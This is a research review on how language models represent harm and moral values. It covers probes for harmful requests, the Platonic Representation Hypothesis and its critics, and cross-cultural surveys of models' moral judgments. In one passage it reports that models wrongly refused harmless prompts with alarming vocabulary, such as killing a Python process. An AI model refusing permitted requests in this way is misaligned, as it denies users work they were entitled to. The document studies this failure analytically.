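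Models also seem to separate harm from other moral concerns. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) notes that moral foundations theory predicts that care belongs with fairness. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 14 models and found that in most of them, care and purity each stood apart, while fairness was grouped with loyalty and authority. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 of the 14. This is hard to reconcile with a single scale from right to wrong, though a model could have such a scale as well as more specific concepts.

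### Harm, topic or wording?

Wang and colleagues found that probes responded to the phrasing of malicious requests. They also tested a simple classifier that only counts words and short phrases. On data similar to its training data, its accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was usually above 95%. A direction in a model's activations could therefore do as well on the same data by responding only to vocabulary.

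Their probes did much worse on unfamiliar collections of requests, recognising between 0% and 43% of the malicious ones. A misplaced cut-off may explain part of this failure. In the worked example, the direction ranked the Swahili prompts correctly, but the forgery prompt fell on the harmless side of the cut-off. We can't tell that problem from a useless direction by looking at accuracy figures alone. But a misplaced cut-off would not explain why rewording innocent requests changed how the probes classed them.

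The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of a set of harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary, such as a question about how to kill (stop) a Python process on a computer. Zhao's team tested only the prompts from this set that their models had wrongly refused, and their harmfulness score correctly classed 79% to 100% of them as harmless. The teams used different models, training examples and ways of reading the internal numbers, so we can't say which difference mattered. Still, the comparison suggests that models contain better information about harm than a badly trained probe will find.

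Matched pairs can partly solve this problem. In 2024, Xu's team paired a request for instructions on making a bomb with a request for instructions on making breakfast, so the phrasing was the same but the topic still differed. To separate topic from harm, researchers would also need harmless requests about bombs, such as asking how engineers dispose of them, and harmful requests about breakfast, such as asking how to poison it.

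### What "harmful" means in these datasets

Most of these experiments classify requests, whereas philosophers who define harm usually discuss events. In these datasets, "harmful" usually means something like "a request that a developer would want the model to refuse". A question about how to set a broken arm concerns a serious injury, but nobody wants a model to refuse it. A request for help copying a film illegally may be on a developer's list of things to refuse, even if the copying would leave nobody noticeably worse off.

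Forbidden requests are an institutional category, which depends on the rules that companies and researchers set for models. The category overlaps with harm because developers forbid many requests to protect people, much as breaking the speed limit overlaps with driving dangerously. A model could learn the category well by learning about danger, the rules, or both. To find out which, researchers would have to look at requests that are forbidden but harmless, or harmful but allowed.

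The people who write the rules and the examples also come from particular places. Aziz took the harmful prompts from three English-language collections built to test whether models misbehave, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) argues that the examples of harm a system is given are overwhelmingly in its builders' languages. What counts as a threat or a joke depends on dialect and community, so a system may silence people whose ordinary speech resembles its examples of harm.

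The paper recommends looking for harmful behaviour, which it considers more stable across languages than harmful vocabulary. Blackmail, for example, is recognisable in any language once we know what the blackmailer demands and threatens. This approach should help with insults and slang. It would help less with the burial, where what the family did is not in dispute.

### What translated prompts can test

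Suppose researchers write an English request for help planning a funeral without religious rites, label it harmless, and translate it into the language of the hill villagers, who think such a funeral harms the dead, without changing the label. If a model trained on the villagers' own writing gives the translation a high score for harm, the researchers will count that as an error, although the villagers would agree with the model. A model that applies English-language judgments in every language will do better on the test than one that has learned what the villagers think.

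Translated prompts can show whether a model's concept survives a change of language, but not whether speakers of those languages share it, because nobody has asked them. Aziz and colleagues used Google Translate for their main dataset and checked the results by translating them back into English. They note that this check does not measure whether different cultures interpret harmfulness the same way. Xu and colleagues suggested in 2024 that when an English direction makes errors in another language, the cause might be a difference in values. With translated labels, however, those errors could just as well come from a bad translation or the model's weak grasp of the language. The study of Chinese values has a similar limitation, since Spanish and Arabic speakers did not help decide which acts upheld harmony.

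Aziz's team also used IndoSafety, a collection of harmful prompts written or edited by native speakers of Indonesian and several of the country's regional languages. It covers local concerns that a translated collection would miss, including religious and ethnic tensions, supernatural claims and misinterpretations of Pancasila, Indonesia's state ideology. The best classifiers reached a balanced accuracy of about 0.9 in Qwen and Gemma and 0.71 in Llama (chance is 0.5), using one example of each class from the new language to set the cut-off.

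This is better evidence than translation provides, because Indonesians helped decide what was harmful. But the harmless prompts in the test still came from Alpaca, so a classifier could do well by separating sensitive subjects from ordinary ones. The classifiers had most trouble with leaks of private information, misleading information and excessive reliance on chatbots, all of which people can discuss without alarming words. A model that flags misreadings of Pancasila matches an Indonesian list of what a chatbot should refuse, but that list may cover harms, political offences or both.

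## When separately trained models agree, is the world the reason?

Models trained only on photographs and models trained only on text agree to some extent about which things are similar. If a vision model places a picture of a dog near a picture of a wolf, a language model tends to place their captions near each other too. Nobody designed the models to agree, so perhaps they agree because they have learned about the same world. If models also agree about harm for that reason, their agreement is evidence that harmful events really have something in common.

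*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that as neural networks grow and learn from more varied data, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's prisoners in a cave, who see only shadows on a wall. In the analogy, training data are the shadows, and better models recover more of the world outside the cave. The natural abstraction hypothesis makes a similar prediction about capable learners in general, but Huh and colleagues started from measurements of existing networks.

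### Counting shared neighbours

Researchers cannot compare two models' internal numbers directly, because the models may use lists of numbers that differ in length and, as with the bilingual models, may encode the same information along different axes. Researchers can instead measure representational similarity, the degree to which two models match in how they rank items by similarity.

Huh and colleagues mainly did this by counting shared nearest neighbours. They gave pictures from Wikipedia to a vision model and the pictures' captions to a language model. For each picture, they found the other pictures that the vision model represented most similarly. They did the same for the captions and calculated how much the two sets overlapped. Suppose the three nearest neighbours of a picture of a dog on a beach are a wolf, a puppy and a surfer in the vision model, and a wolf, a puppy and a cat in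 the language model. Two of the three match, so this picture scores 0.67. The overall score is the average across all the pictures.

The better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbours matched those of vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on a wide range of tasks resembled one another more than the weaker ones did. But the scores between language and vision models reached only 0.16, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or reflects major differences.

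"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons why models would converge. The more tasks a model has to do, the fewer representations work well for all of them. Large models are also more likely than small ones to find the best representation, and neural networks tend to settle on simple solutions. These pressures don't always favour the truth. If "phrased like a threat" is simpler than "harmful" and predicts the labels nearly as well, many models could converge on the simpler concept.

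### Why models of one world might match

Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical argument about an idealised world that consists of a series of separate events. Some kinds of event tend to happen close together, and pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how strongly they do:

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))].

P(a, b) is the probability that a and b happen together, and P(a) × P(b) is what that probability would be if they were unrelated. With base-2 logarithms, the PMI is 0 if the events are unrelated, 1 if they happen together twice as often as chance predicts, and −1 if they happen together half as often.

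In this invented example, someone watches a playground for 1,000 minutes. A child falls in 100 of them, a child cries in 100, and birds sing in 500.

| Pair of events | Minutes together | Expected by chance | Ratio | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling and crying | 40 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Falling and birdsong | 50 | 50 | 1 | 0 |
| Crying and birdsong | 25 | 50 | 0.5 | −1 |

A network can learn to distinguish pairs of events that happened close together from pairs picked at random. Huh and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, the best solution gives each event a list of numbers such that the inner product of any two lists equals the events' PMI plus a constant. (The inner product is found by multiplying the lists number by number and adding the results.) Here, if the constant is zero, the lists could be (2, 0) for falling, (1, 1) for crying and (0, −1) for birdsong. Falling and crying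 give 2 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 2, which is their PMI. Rotating all three lists by the same angle leaves the inner products unchanged, so two networks could learn different numbers and still reproduce the same table.

Now suppose one network learns from film of the playground and another from written notes. If each event corresponds to exactly one image and exactly one sentence, falling and crying occur together as often in the film and the notes as they did on the playground, so both networks learn the same table. The argument depends on this one-to-one relation, called a bijection, in which every observation preserves all the information about the event behind it.

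Real observations rarely meet that condition. If parents wrote about falls only when a child cried, the notes would mention just 40 falls, all with crying, and the PMI would rise from 2 to about 3.3. A network could learn this figure exactly and still be wrong about how often falls make children cry.

Some information also appears in only one medium. A reviewer asked how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". A photograph can show an unburied body, but not that the man's family owed him a funeral. Huh and colleagues accept this limitation and suggest that models will agree only as far as their inputs contain the same information. In a preliminary test, more detailed captions raised the agreement between text models and picture models. The argument therefore gives us reason to expect agreement about falls, but much less reason to expect it about values.

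Most language models also learn by predicting the next word, not by sorting pairs, so the proof does not cover them directly. Huh and colleagues cite other work suggesting that predictive training picks up similar patterns.

### How much of the agreement is chance?

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that many similarity scores rise with model size even when the models have nothing in common. When models use more numbers to represent each item but researchers don't test more items, chance matches raise the score. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so models with more layers have more chances to score high by accident.

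To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that captions no longer belonged to their pictures, then measured the similarity again. Whatever similarity remains after many such shuffles is accidental. They set a threshold that accidental scores exceed no more than 5% of the time, and rescaled the real score so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect match stays at 1:

corrected score = (observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold).

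Scores below the threshold count as 0, and scores above it are rescaled. For example, with a threshold of 0.20, an observed score of 0.28 becomes 0.10. When the reported score was the best match between layers, the best match was also taken in every shuffle.

They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned pictures. Before the correction, pairs with more capable language models were more similar by every kind of measure. Afterwards, this trend was much weaker for measures that compare the whole arrangement of items. The correlation between similarity and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA, a common measure of this type, and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance, another such measure. For shared nearest neighbours, it stayed near 0.85.

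The shared-neighbour score has a low chance level to begin with. If each item has ten nearest neighbours among 1,023 others, unrelated models will share about 1% of them, so a score of 0.16 is roughly 16 times chance. (Picking the best pair of layers raises the chance level somewhat.)

The models therefore seem to agree about which items are neighbours, and more capable models agree more. But Gröger and colleagues found no such agreement about distances, even between close neighbours. Two models could both place a wolf and a puppy next to a dog and disagree about how much closer the puppy is. The researchers call their revised hypothesis "Aristotelian", after Plato's student, and regard it as a refinement of the original. It is a weaker claim, because models can have the same neighbours without matching in their whole arrangement.

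This distinction matters for harm, although the experiments used Wikipedia pictures rather than moral judgments. Models that agree about neighbours might all place a broken arm near a sprain, and a stolen pension near a stolen car. A broad concept of harm must also connect the broken arm with the stolen pension, which may be far apart in every model. Local agreement is therefore better evidence for shared concepts of injury and theft than for a shared concept of harm.

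### Five theses about shared structure

Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, distinguish five theses that they think the original paper runs together.

| Thesis | What it says about the shared structure | What it would mean for harm |
|---|---|---|
| Representational alignment | It exists | Separately trained models group harmful events in similar ways |
| Convergent alignment | It is growing | Models increasingly agree about which events belong together |
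| Alignment accuracy | It represents the world accurately | The events that models group together really are alike |
| Increasing accuracy | It is becoming more accurate | The groups increasingly match real likenesses |
| Platonic representation | It represents the fundamental structure of reality | Harm is one of the basic features of the world |

Ramidi and Scharp defend only the representational alignment thesis, on which all the others depend. Increasing accuracy and Platonic representation also depend on alignment accuracy. None of these theses requires agreement between models to grow, so evidence that models are becoming more alike does not show that they are becoming more accurate.

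Ramidi and Scharp reject Platonic representation and take no position on the three theses in between. They point out that many philosophers who think "good" and "ought" describe something real still think that what these words describe depends on more basic facts. They add that many ordinary words might have definitions as contrived as that of "grue" when stated in fundamental terms.

A realist about harm can accept all this. Measles is a real disease, although nobody thinks it is part of the fundamental structure of reality, and harm could be real in the same way. It is also unclear how far Huh and colleagues accept the Platonic thesis, because they mostly describe a statistical model of the events that produce our data. Alignment accuracy is the thesis that matters most for harm.

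### Models can agree about dragons

Separately trained models can agree about dragons even though dragons don't exist. In English text, "dragon" occurs in similar contexts to "serpent" and "monster". The Portuguese word for a dragon has a similar relation to *serpente* and *monstro*, and pictures of dragons resemble pictures of serpents and monsters. Ramidi and Scharp use this example against the Platonic hypothesis. They object that its mathematics treats every text and picture as an observation of an event, when plenty of writing records no observation.

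If stories from many societies connect curses with envy, illness and revenge, models trained on different languages will represent curses in similar ways, but that similarity won't show that a curse ever made anyone ill. Likewise, if many peoples fear that the unburied dead suffer, models trained on their writing could all represent leaving the dead unburied as harming them, whether or not the dead can suffer.

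Models agree about serpents, which exist, as well as dragons, which don't, so we need evidence other than agreement to tell whether harm is real. Automatic wildlife cameras photograph serpents but never dragons, and X-rays show fractures whatever the patient's family believes. Nothing comparable records harm to the dead, so a model can learn about it only from what people say and do.

A realist could reply that a model's representation of dragons is accurate about the stories, just as readers can be right about Harry Potter. Similarly, a model that classes an improper burial as harmful could be accurate about what many people believe. But that is a weaker claim than saying the model is accurate about what happens to the dead man.

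### Would the models' success otherwise be a miracle?

A well-known argument in the philosophy of science concludes both that our most successful theories are approximately true and that the things they mention, such as electrons, exist. This view is called realism, and the philosopher Hilary Putnam wrote that it is "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". For example, engineers use the theory of relativity to make satellite navigation work, which would be an extraordinary coincidence if the theory were badly wrong.

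Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, extend this argument to neural networks. Networks accurately predict data outside their training set. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that this would be miraculous if a network's representations did not at least roughly correspond to things in the training data, and therefore in the natural world. They suggest that this correspondence could also explain why models converge, because better predictors would all approach the true structure of whatever generated the data.

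Critics of the original argument say it ignores how common false theories are. Suppose one theory in a thousand is roughly true and always succeeds, while 5% of the false ones also succeed. In a thousand theories, about 50 of the successful ones would then be false and only one would be true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point to a newer version of the argument, by Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann, that avoids this mistake. The problem is still relevant to networks, because training keeps whatever predicts well. For example, the probes that learned how people phrase malicious requests were very successful on familiar data.

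A more serious difficulty is the step from the training data to the natural world. We check a temperature forecast against a thermometer, but a language model's prediction against what someone wrote. A model trained on medieval medical texts could learn to predict which patients a physician would bleed and which humour he would blame. Learning what physicians believed would explain its success, even though the patients had no imbalance of humours.

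Some writing depends heavily on how things turned out. A model that predicts the later entries in a patient's notes has to learn how long a broken wrist takes to heal, because a doctor who wrote that it healed overnight would soon have to correct the notes. So the argument gives us some reason to be realists about bodily injury. It also supports a kind of realism about humiliation, since a model can learn from text how people behave after someone insults them in public.

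In the burial case, the argument supports realism only about what people think and do. A model might predict that the villagers will condemn the family and that the mourners will grieve. Its success would be evidence that it had learned the villagers' attitudes, which are real facts about them. To conclude that the dead man was harmed, a moral realist would also have to claim that those attitudes respond to harms to the dead, and the model's success gives no reason to believe that. More generally, a model's success at predicting what people say about values supports realism about the causes of what they say, which may be nothing more than their upbringing and beliefs.

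Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, describes the underlying dispute as one between structural realism and structural idealism. Realists think science discovers structures that exist independently in nature, while idealists think people impose structures on experience to organise it and make predictions. Culcu reasons that if networks discover real patterns, networks with different designs should converge. But they could also converge if idealism is right, as long as the people who produced their training data had imposed the same structures on it.

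### Agreement as shared practice

*Reality and Practice* (2026) accepts the mathematics and that models are converging, but rejects the Platonic interpretation. The mathematics compares only the relations between items, and the endpoint it identifies is a table of how often things occur together in whatever process generates the data. The mathematics does not require an ideal object behind the data.

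The paper draws instead on the later work of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. He thought that the members of many categories share no single feature but are linked by overlapping likenesses, as members of a family may share a nose, a walk or a temper. On this reading, people develop useful categories as they deal with a physical world that limits what will work. Pictures and sentences match because the same people produce both in the course of the same activities. The structure that models share then reflects human practice at one time, and it should change as the practice does.

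This reading fits concept creep well. If people start using "trauma" for milder events, models trained on the new text should all shift in the same direction, even if no one has discovered anything about trauma. The reading is harder to distinguish from realism for fractures, because badly set bones heal crooked, so practices that ignored the difference between a fracture and a bruise would not work well anywhere.

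Ramidi and Scharp offer a similar account that gives the world a larger role. Someone describing a hike is likely to mention mountains, trails and camping, because these things occur together in people's experience. Patterns in experience cause patterns in texts and pictures, which models then learn. This explains why models agree about dogs, and it allows for words like "dragon" that don't refer to anything real. But it means the models learn about the world as people experience it, including things people imagine and leaving out things they overlook.

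### What is a representation about?

Even if models agree because of the world, we still have to ask which part of the world their shared representations are about. Suppose seeing a dog usually produces a certain state in an animal's brain, but seeing a horse in poor light sometimes produces it too. The state could represent dogs and be wrong when the animal sees a horse, or it could represent "dog, or horse in poor light" and always be right. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called the problem of choosing between these readings the disjunction problem.

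Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that measures of agreement cannot settle what a direction in a model represents. A direction that responds to both injuries and angry wording might represent harm and sometimes respond to angry wording by mistake, or it might represent "harm or angry wording" and make no mistake. If another model responds to the same mixture, the two agree perfectly, but their agreement doesn't show which interpretation is correct.

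Landau and Keren cite the results of Gröger and colleagues as a practical example of the problem, but the two issues are different. Correcting for chance can show that models match more closely than they would by accident, but even a perfect match doesn't show what the matching states represent.

Landau and Keren suggest looking at the function of a system's internal states. On this approach, known as teleosemantics, a state whose function is to detect dogs is wrong when a horse triggers it. Traditional versions held that such functions come from evolution, which would mean that the states of language models represent nothing. Shea allows functions to come from learning too, provided that the state helps the system succeed. What a state represents also depends on how the rest of the system uses it, so Landau and Keren recommend studying what representations do in particular tasks.

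If this is right, the way a model learns affects what its concept of harm is about. In a model that only predicts text, the concept succeeds whenever it helps predict what people write, such as that the villagers will call the burial harmful. It might therefore represent what people call harmful rather than harm itself. A model that recommended treatments, and adjusted them when patients got worse, would succeed only if the patients did well. Its concept would more plausibly be about harm itself, at least harm to the body. The two models could agree about every fracture even if one represents harm and the other represents what people call harmful.

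### Rival causes of agreement

The best evidence that the world causes agreement comes from models that learn from very different data. Ramidi and Scharp describe an experiment in which researchers matched a vision model's categories to a language model's words by comparing only the relations within each model, without any examples of pictures paired with words. The method classified 51.1% of pictures correctly across ten categories, compared with 10% for guessing. Huh and colleagues found that colours are arranged in roughly the same way whether a model learns from which colours appear together in pictures or from how words are used in text. Overlapping training text cannot explain these matches, because the pictures are a separate source of information.

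Human biology might explain some of them, however. The arrangement of colours also matches how people perceive colour, and ordinary cameras record only the light that human eyes can detect. Ramidi and Scharp note that photographers usually work at human eye level too, and that engineers design audio equipment for human ears. They also describe what happens when someone holds one hand in warm water and the other in cold, then puts both in water at room temperature. The water feels cold to the first hand and hot to the second. People everywhere could agree about this because they have similar bodies, even though the water has only one temperature.

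Whether something is harmful can depend on the victim's biology, as when chocolate poisons a dog, without depending on the biology of the person judging it. But if people overlook the suffering of fish because fish have no facial expressions we recognise, our biology is distorting our judgment. In that case, models trained on human writing would probably all make the same mistake.

Ramidi and Scharp also ask whether aliens from a very different planet would share our representations. Creatures that float in a dense ocean might have no reason to connect falling with injury. This would show the connection is local, but falls would still injure people on Earth.

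Shared text is a more serious alternative explanation when models agree about values. We can rule it out as the whole explanation for agreement about dogs because vision models agree too, but we have no such check for the burial or the secretly leaked diary. A photograph may show the diary on a screen, but someone has to decide whether posting it was harmful. Training models on separate languages reduces the overlap in text, but religions, news stories and translated books cross between languages. Agreement between models trained on separate languages, or between languages inside one model, could therefore reflect what people have borrowed from one another.

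Developers also train their models in similar ways. Some methods for representing words amount to compressing a table of which words appear together, so they tend to arrange words similarly. Ramidi and Scharp cite a prediction that small changes to training, such as a penalty on large internal weights, would weaken the agreement. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that models could also become more alike because researchers often want them to resemble people and choose designs that suit the available hardware.

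The shuffling test limits how much of the agreement similar training can explain. Shuffling the captions leaves each model's overall arrangement intact and changes only which caption goes with which picture. If two models matched only because similar training gave them similarly shaped arrangements, they would match just as well after the shuffle. The agreement about neighbours that Gröger and colleagues found must therefore depend on what the pictures and captions contain, although training methods may still affect which parts of that content the models pick up.

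Ramidi and Scharp suggest separating these causes by building simulated worlds in which researchers control what is real. In one such world, villagers could write about injuries and about a broken taboo that they believe makes people ill. The researchers would know that breaking the taboo has no physical effect. They could train several models on the villagers' writing and others only on records of the villagers' health. If the text models all placed the broken taboo near the injuries and the health models showed no trace of it, the text models would agree because of the villagers' beliefs.

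## Whose moral judgments do models reproduce?

If models learn about harm mainly from what people write and how people rate models' answers, it matters who those people are. Most researchers look for these people's influence by giving a model survey questions and comparing its answers with those of people in many countries. A few analyse what models say in ordinary conversations. A model's answers are only indirect evidence about its concepts, since it can represent a request as harmful and still comply.

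### Estimating the morals of 48 countries

In 2024, Aliah Zewail and three colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o to answer a moral questionnaire as the average person in each of 48 countries would. They published the results in 2026 as *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*. The questions covered the six moral foundations from earlier work by Atari, one of the team. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, reports that the team asked the models each question ten times and collected 103,680 answers. They compared these with answers from 90,802 people, weighted to match each country's mix of ages and sexes.

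To measure the error for a country, the team subtracted the model's estimate from the human average on each of the six foundations, squared the differences, added them up and took the square root. In this invented example, two very different estimates are about equally far from the human answers.

| Foundation | Human average | Estimate A | Estimate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 4.0 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
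| Equality | 3.5 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Proportionality | 3.8 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Loyalty | 3.9 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| Authority | 3.9 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| Purity | 3.8 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Distance from human average | | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Estimate A gets the country's priorities right but understates how concerned its people are about everything. Estimate B gets their overall level of concern nearly right but gives too much weight to care and too little to purity.

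The real models made both kinds of error. They underestimated overall moral concern in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia, and overestimated it in the United States, Canada and Australia. They also tended to overestimate care and underestimate purity. The distances were largest for countries in the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa.

The models overestimated how much Americans care, so they weren't simply giving everyone the answers Americans would give. People may sound more moral in writing than they do on a questionnaire, or developers may have trained the models to sound caring.

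Some of the error may come from rating habits, if Moroccans choose high numbers more readily than Australians do and the models didn't reproduce this difference. Zewail and colleagues found a similar pattern using a different theory of morality and data from 63 countries in 29 languages, so the errors aren't peculiar to one questionnaire, though rating habits could affect both. The purity questions also worked less evenly across nations than those for any other foundation, which makes the shortfall harder to interpret.

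The language of the questions doesn't explain the errors either. The team surveyed another 4,666 people across nine countries in local languages, including Arabic, Spanish and Urdu, and questioned the models in the same languages. The models still underestimated the moral concern of non-Western populations.

Models don't always underemphasize purity, either. In *AI Psychometrics* (2024), several earlier models put more emphasis on authority, loyalty and purity than politically moderate Americans did on the older moral foundations questionnaire. But that study asked models for their own answers, whereas Zewail's team asked them to estimate other people's. A model could rate purity highly in its own answers and still underestimate how much Moroccans value it.

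### Newer models and other surveys

Zewail's team wrote in the Argentine newspaper La Nación that it was still unclear whether newer models, or models trained in languages other than English, make the same errors. Other researchers have found related gaps. *EvalMORAAL* (2025) compared 20 models with the World Values Survey in 55 countries and a Pew survey in 39. The best models matched people's answers closely overall, but models did better for Western regions than for the rest of the world. *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (Münker, 2025) gave several models a moral foundations questionnaire for 19 cultural contexts and found that the models made the cultures look more alike than they are. Neither study shows whether the excess of care has shrunk since GPT-4o.

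"Western bias" may also be too simple a description. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual Large Language Models and cultural diversity*, questioned one model in several languages and compared its answers with two large international surveys. The pattern depended on the subject:

- On anti-civic behaviour, a category that would include cheating on taxes, the model was strict and varied little between countries.
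- On personal and bioethical questions, its answers clustered around values typical of WEIRD countries.
- On political violence, its answers were more spread out.

A model that simply applied Western opinions to everything should not produce such different patterns.

National averages leave out much of the disagreement within a country, so *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) compares models with individuals of different social backgrounds, using survey answers from 29 European countries and Israel. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) instead describes each country by the share of its people who take each side, using survey data from 92 countries. If 60% of a population approves of something and a model gives the approving answer every time, its answers match the majority view but don't reflect the other 40%.

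Small changes in wording can affect all these results. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's moral choices. They concluded that earlier findings from such tasks could not be upheld. A difference between countries or languages is therefore informative only if it is larger than the effect of trivial rewording.

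### Does a multilingual model answer as one speaker or many?

*Polyglots or Multitudes?* (Labat, Ollion and Yvon, 2026) tested whether a multilingual model expresses the same opinions in every language, as a multilingual person presumably would, or different ones, like a crowd of people who each speak one language. The study used questions from a European values survey that human translators had already put into eight languages. It gave them to more than thirty models and varied the order of the answer options, the symbols that marked them and the last character of the prompt.

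Larger models trained to follow instructions were more consistent overall, but consistency depended heavily on the question. The models all gave the same answer in every language to some questions, but their answers to others varied. Even the consistent instruction-trained models all seemed to answer some questions differently depending on the language.

An earlier study by Aksoy (2024) gave the six-foundation questionnaire to four models in eight languages, including Arabic, Farsi, Japanese and Russian, and also found significant variation. Because Labat and colleagues used only human translations and varied the format systematically, they could be more confident that language caused the variation. But their eight languages are all European, so speakers of those languages may disagree less than speakers of Farsi and Japanese do.

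The language of a request can also affect which culture a model's answer reflects. Jain and Chopra (2026), in *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, wrote 20 requests for advice on subjects such as health, business and education, none of which mentioned a culture. They put the requests to five small and medium-sized models in English, Hindi, Chinese, Swahili, Hebrew and Brazilian Portuguese. They translated all the answers into English and had another model judge which culture each one reflected. The judge matched most answers to a culture associated with the original language, even though it saw only English.

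Jain and Chopra also asked one model more than 750 factual questions about 29 regions. Its accuracy on each country varied with the language of the question, far more than chance would explain. Adding random strings of characters to the questions lowered accuracy, but the choice of string made no significant difference.

These experiments tested advice and factual knowledge, not moral judgment, but they suggest how a model could seem to have different values in different languages. Suppose someone asks in Hindi whether to move away from elderly parents. If the model assumes that the user lives in India and that the parents expect support, it may advise staying. It might give an English speaker the same advice if the prompt stated those details. The model would then be applying the same values in both languages but assuming different situations.

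### The values Claude expresses

Conversations with chatbots rarely take the form of a survey, so they provide a different kind of evidence. In July 2026, Anthropic published *Claude's values across models and languages*, a study of 309,815 anonymised conversations with three versions of its chatbot. The conversations came from two weeks in May, according to The Decoder, and all involved subjective tasks. Anthropic sampled roughly 5,000 conversations for each model in each of the 20 languages most used on its website.

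The researchers had Claude label each conversation for 339 values, such as encouragement, accuracy and harm reduction. They then looked for values that tended to occur together and reduced the labels to four scales:

- deference to caution
- warmth to rigour
- depth to brevity
- candour to execution, where "execution" means producing a polished and confident result

The analysis adjusted for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed. Otherwise, Claude might have seemed warmer in Hindi only because Hindi speakers asked for comfort more often.

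Claude's responses were warmest in Hindi and Arabic and most rigorous in English and Russian. They were most cautious in English and most deferential in Arabic. Two people who asked about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, might therefore form different impressions of how good it was.

The models differed too. Opus 4.7's conversations, for example, were on average 0.24 standard deviations more cautious than the average across all conversations. If the positions follow a bell curve, about 59% of its conversations would be more cautious than that overall average, compared with 50% for a typical model. Anthropic calls such differences small compared with the variation between conversations, and the four scales together account for only 15% of the variation in values.

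The scale closest to harm runs from deference to caution, and it was one of the two that varied least between languages. Even a large variation would show only how often Claude mentions risks in each language, not which events it considers harmful. Claude also did the labelling, so if it recognises caution more easily in English than in Arabic, some of the difference between the languages could come from the labels.

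Anthropic does not know what causes the differences. Developers may be better at teaching consistent values in languages with more training data, or the text in some languages may come disproportionately from professional writing. Some differences may reflect what speakers of a language consider polite, in which case removing them could make Claude worse for those users.

### What people and models learn from a story

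In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) asked people and models what lesson they drew from a story, whereas surveys and conversations usually start from a stated question. One reader of Aesop's fable about the ant and the grasshopper may conclude that hard work pays off, and another that those with plenty should share.

The researchers took the plot summary of one novel from each of 14 countries and translated every summary into the languages of all 14. Three people read each version and each wrote a moral for it, which gave 588 human morals. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, did the same task, with instructions to respond as a native speaker from the relevant country. To compare two morals, the researchers turned each into a list of numbers and calculated the cosine similarity between the lists.

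Two people who wrote in different languages had an average similarity of 0.42, and two who wrote in the same language averaged only 0.011 higher, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054). Most of the variation was therefore between individuals, not languages. Reading a translation instead of the original made no detectable difference.

The leading models wrote morals that resembled the human ones, and human judges preferred the models' morals. But the models' morals varied much less between languages than people's did and drew on a narrower range of widely shared values. Judges may like a moral because almost everyone can accept it. A model that writes such morals could please readers in all 14 countries while leaving out lessons that only some of them would draw.

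Wu and Piper suspected that some participants had used AI, so they replaced the human morals that were too similar to the models' answers, about 12% of the total. Some of these may have been written without AI, in which case replacing them could have exaggerated the difference between people and models. The results held when Wu and Piper put the discarded morals back in.

### How disagreement disappears from the labels

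Developers often use human ratings to teach a model which answers are harmful, but raters disagree. If developers label each answer by majority vote, the labels depend on who the raters were. In this invented example, 40 hill villagers and 60 townspeople judge four chatbot answers.

| Chatbot answer | Villagers who call it harmful | Townspeople who call it harmful | Total out of 100 | Majority label |
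|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains how to break someone's arm | 38 of 40 | 57 of 60 | 95 | Harmful |
| Suggests a public insult | 8 of 40 | 48 of 60 | 56 | Harmful |
| Advises a family to skip the burial rites | 36 of 40 | 9 of 60 | 45 | Harmless |
| Gives sarcastic advice about a diet | 18 of 40 | 27 of 60 | 45 | Harmless |

The advice about burial counts as harmless although 90% of the villagers object to it. If 60 villagers and 40 townspeople had judged in the same proportions, the advice would have counted as harmful and the insult as harmless. A model trained on these labels would learn the opinion of whichever community supplied more raters, and the labels would not show that anyone had disagreed.

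Recording the percentage as well as the label helps, but developers also have to record which group each rater belongs to, so that they can distinguish disagreement between communities from disagreement within them. The burial advice and the diet advice both score 45%, but the two communities disagree about the burial, while opinion about the diet is divided in the same way within each.

Researchers at Google have built two datasets of judgments by raters from different countries. For DICES, raters in the United States and India judged the safety of conversations with a chatbot. For D3CODE, more than 4,000 people in 21 countries rated the offensiveness of about 4,500 sentences and answered questions about the six moral foundations. Their judgments of offence, which is not the same as harm, varied substantially between regions and were related to their moral values.

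Another approach is to decide in advance which issues people are allowed to disagree on. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment*, built a test of 4,750 questions and answers in 14 languages. Annotators first sorted the issues into consensus issues, which have a legal, scientific or ethical standard, and pluralism issues, which don't. A good answer had to defend the accepted view on consensus issues and be balanced and sensitive to local culture on pluralism issues.

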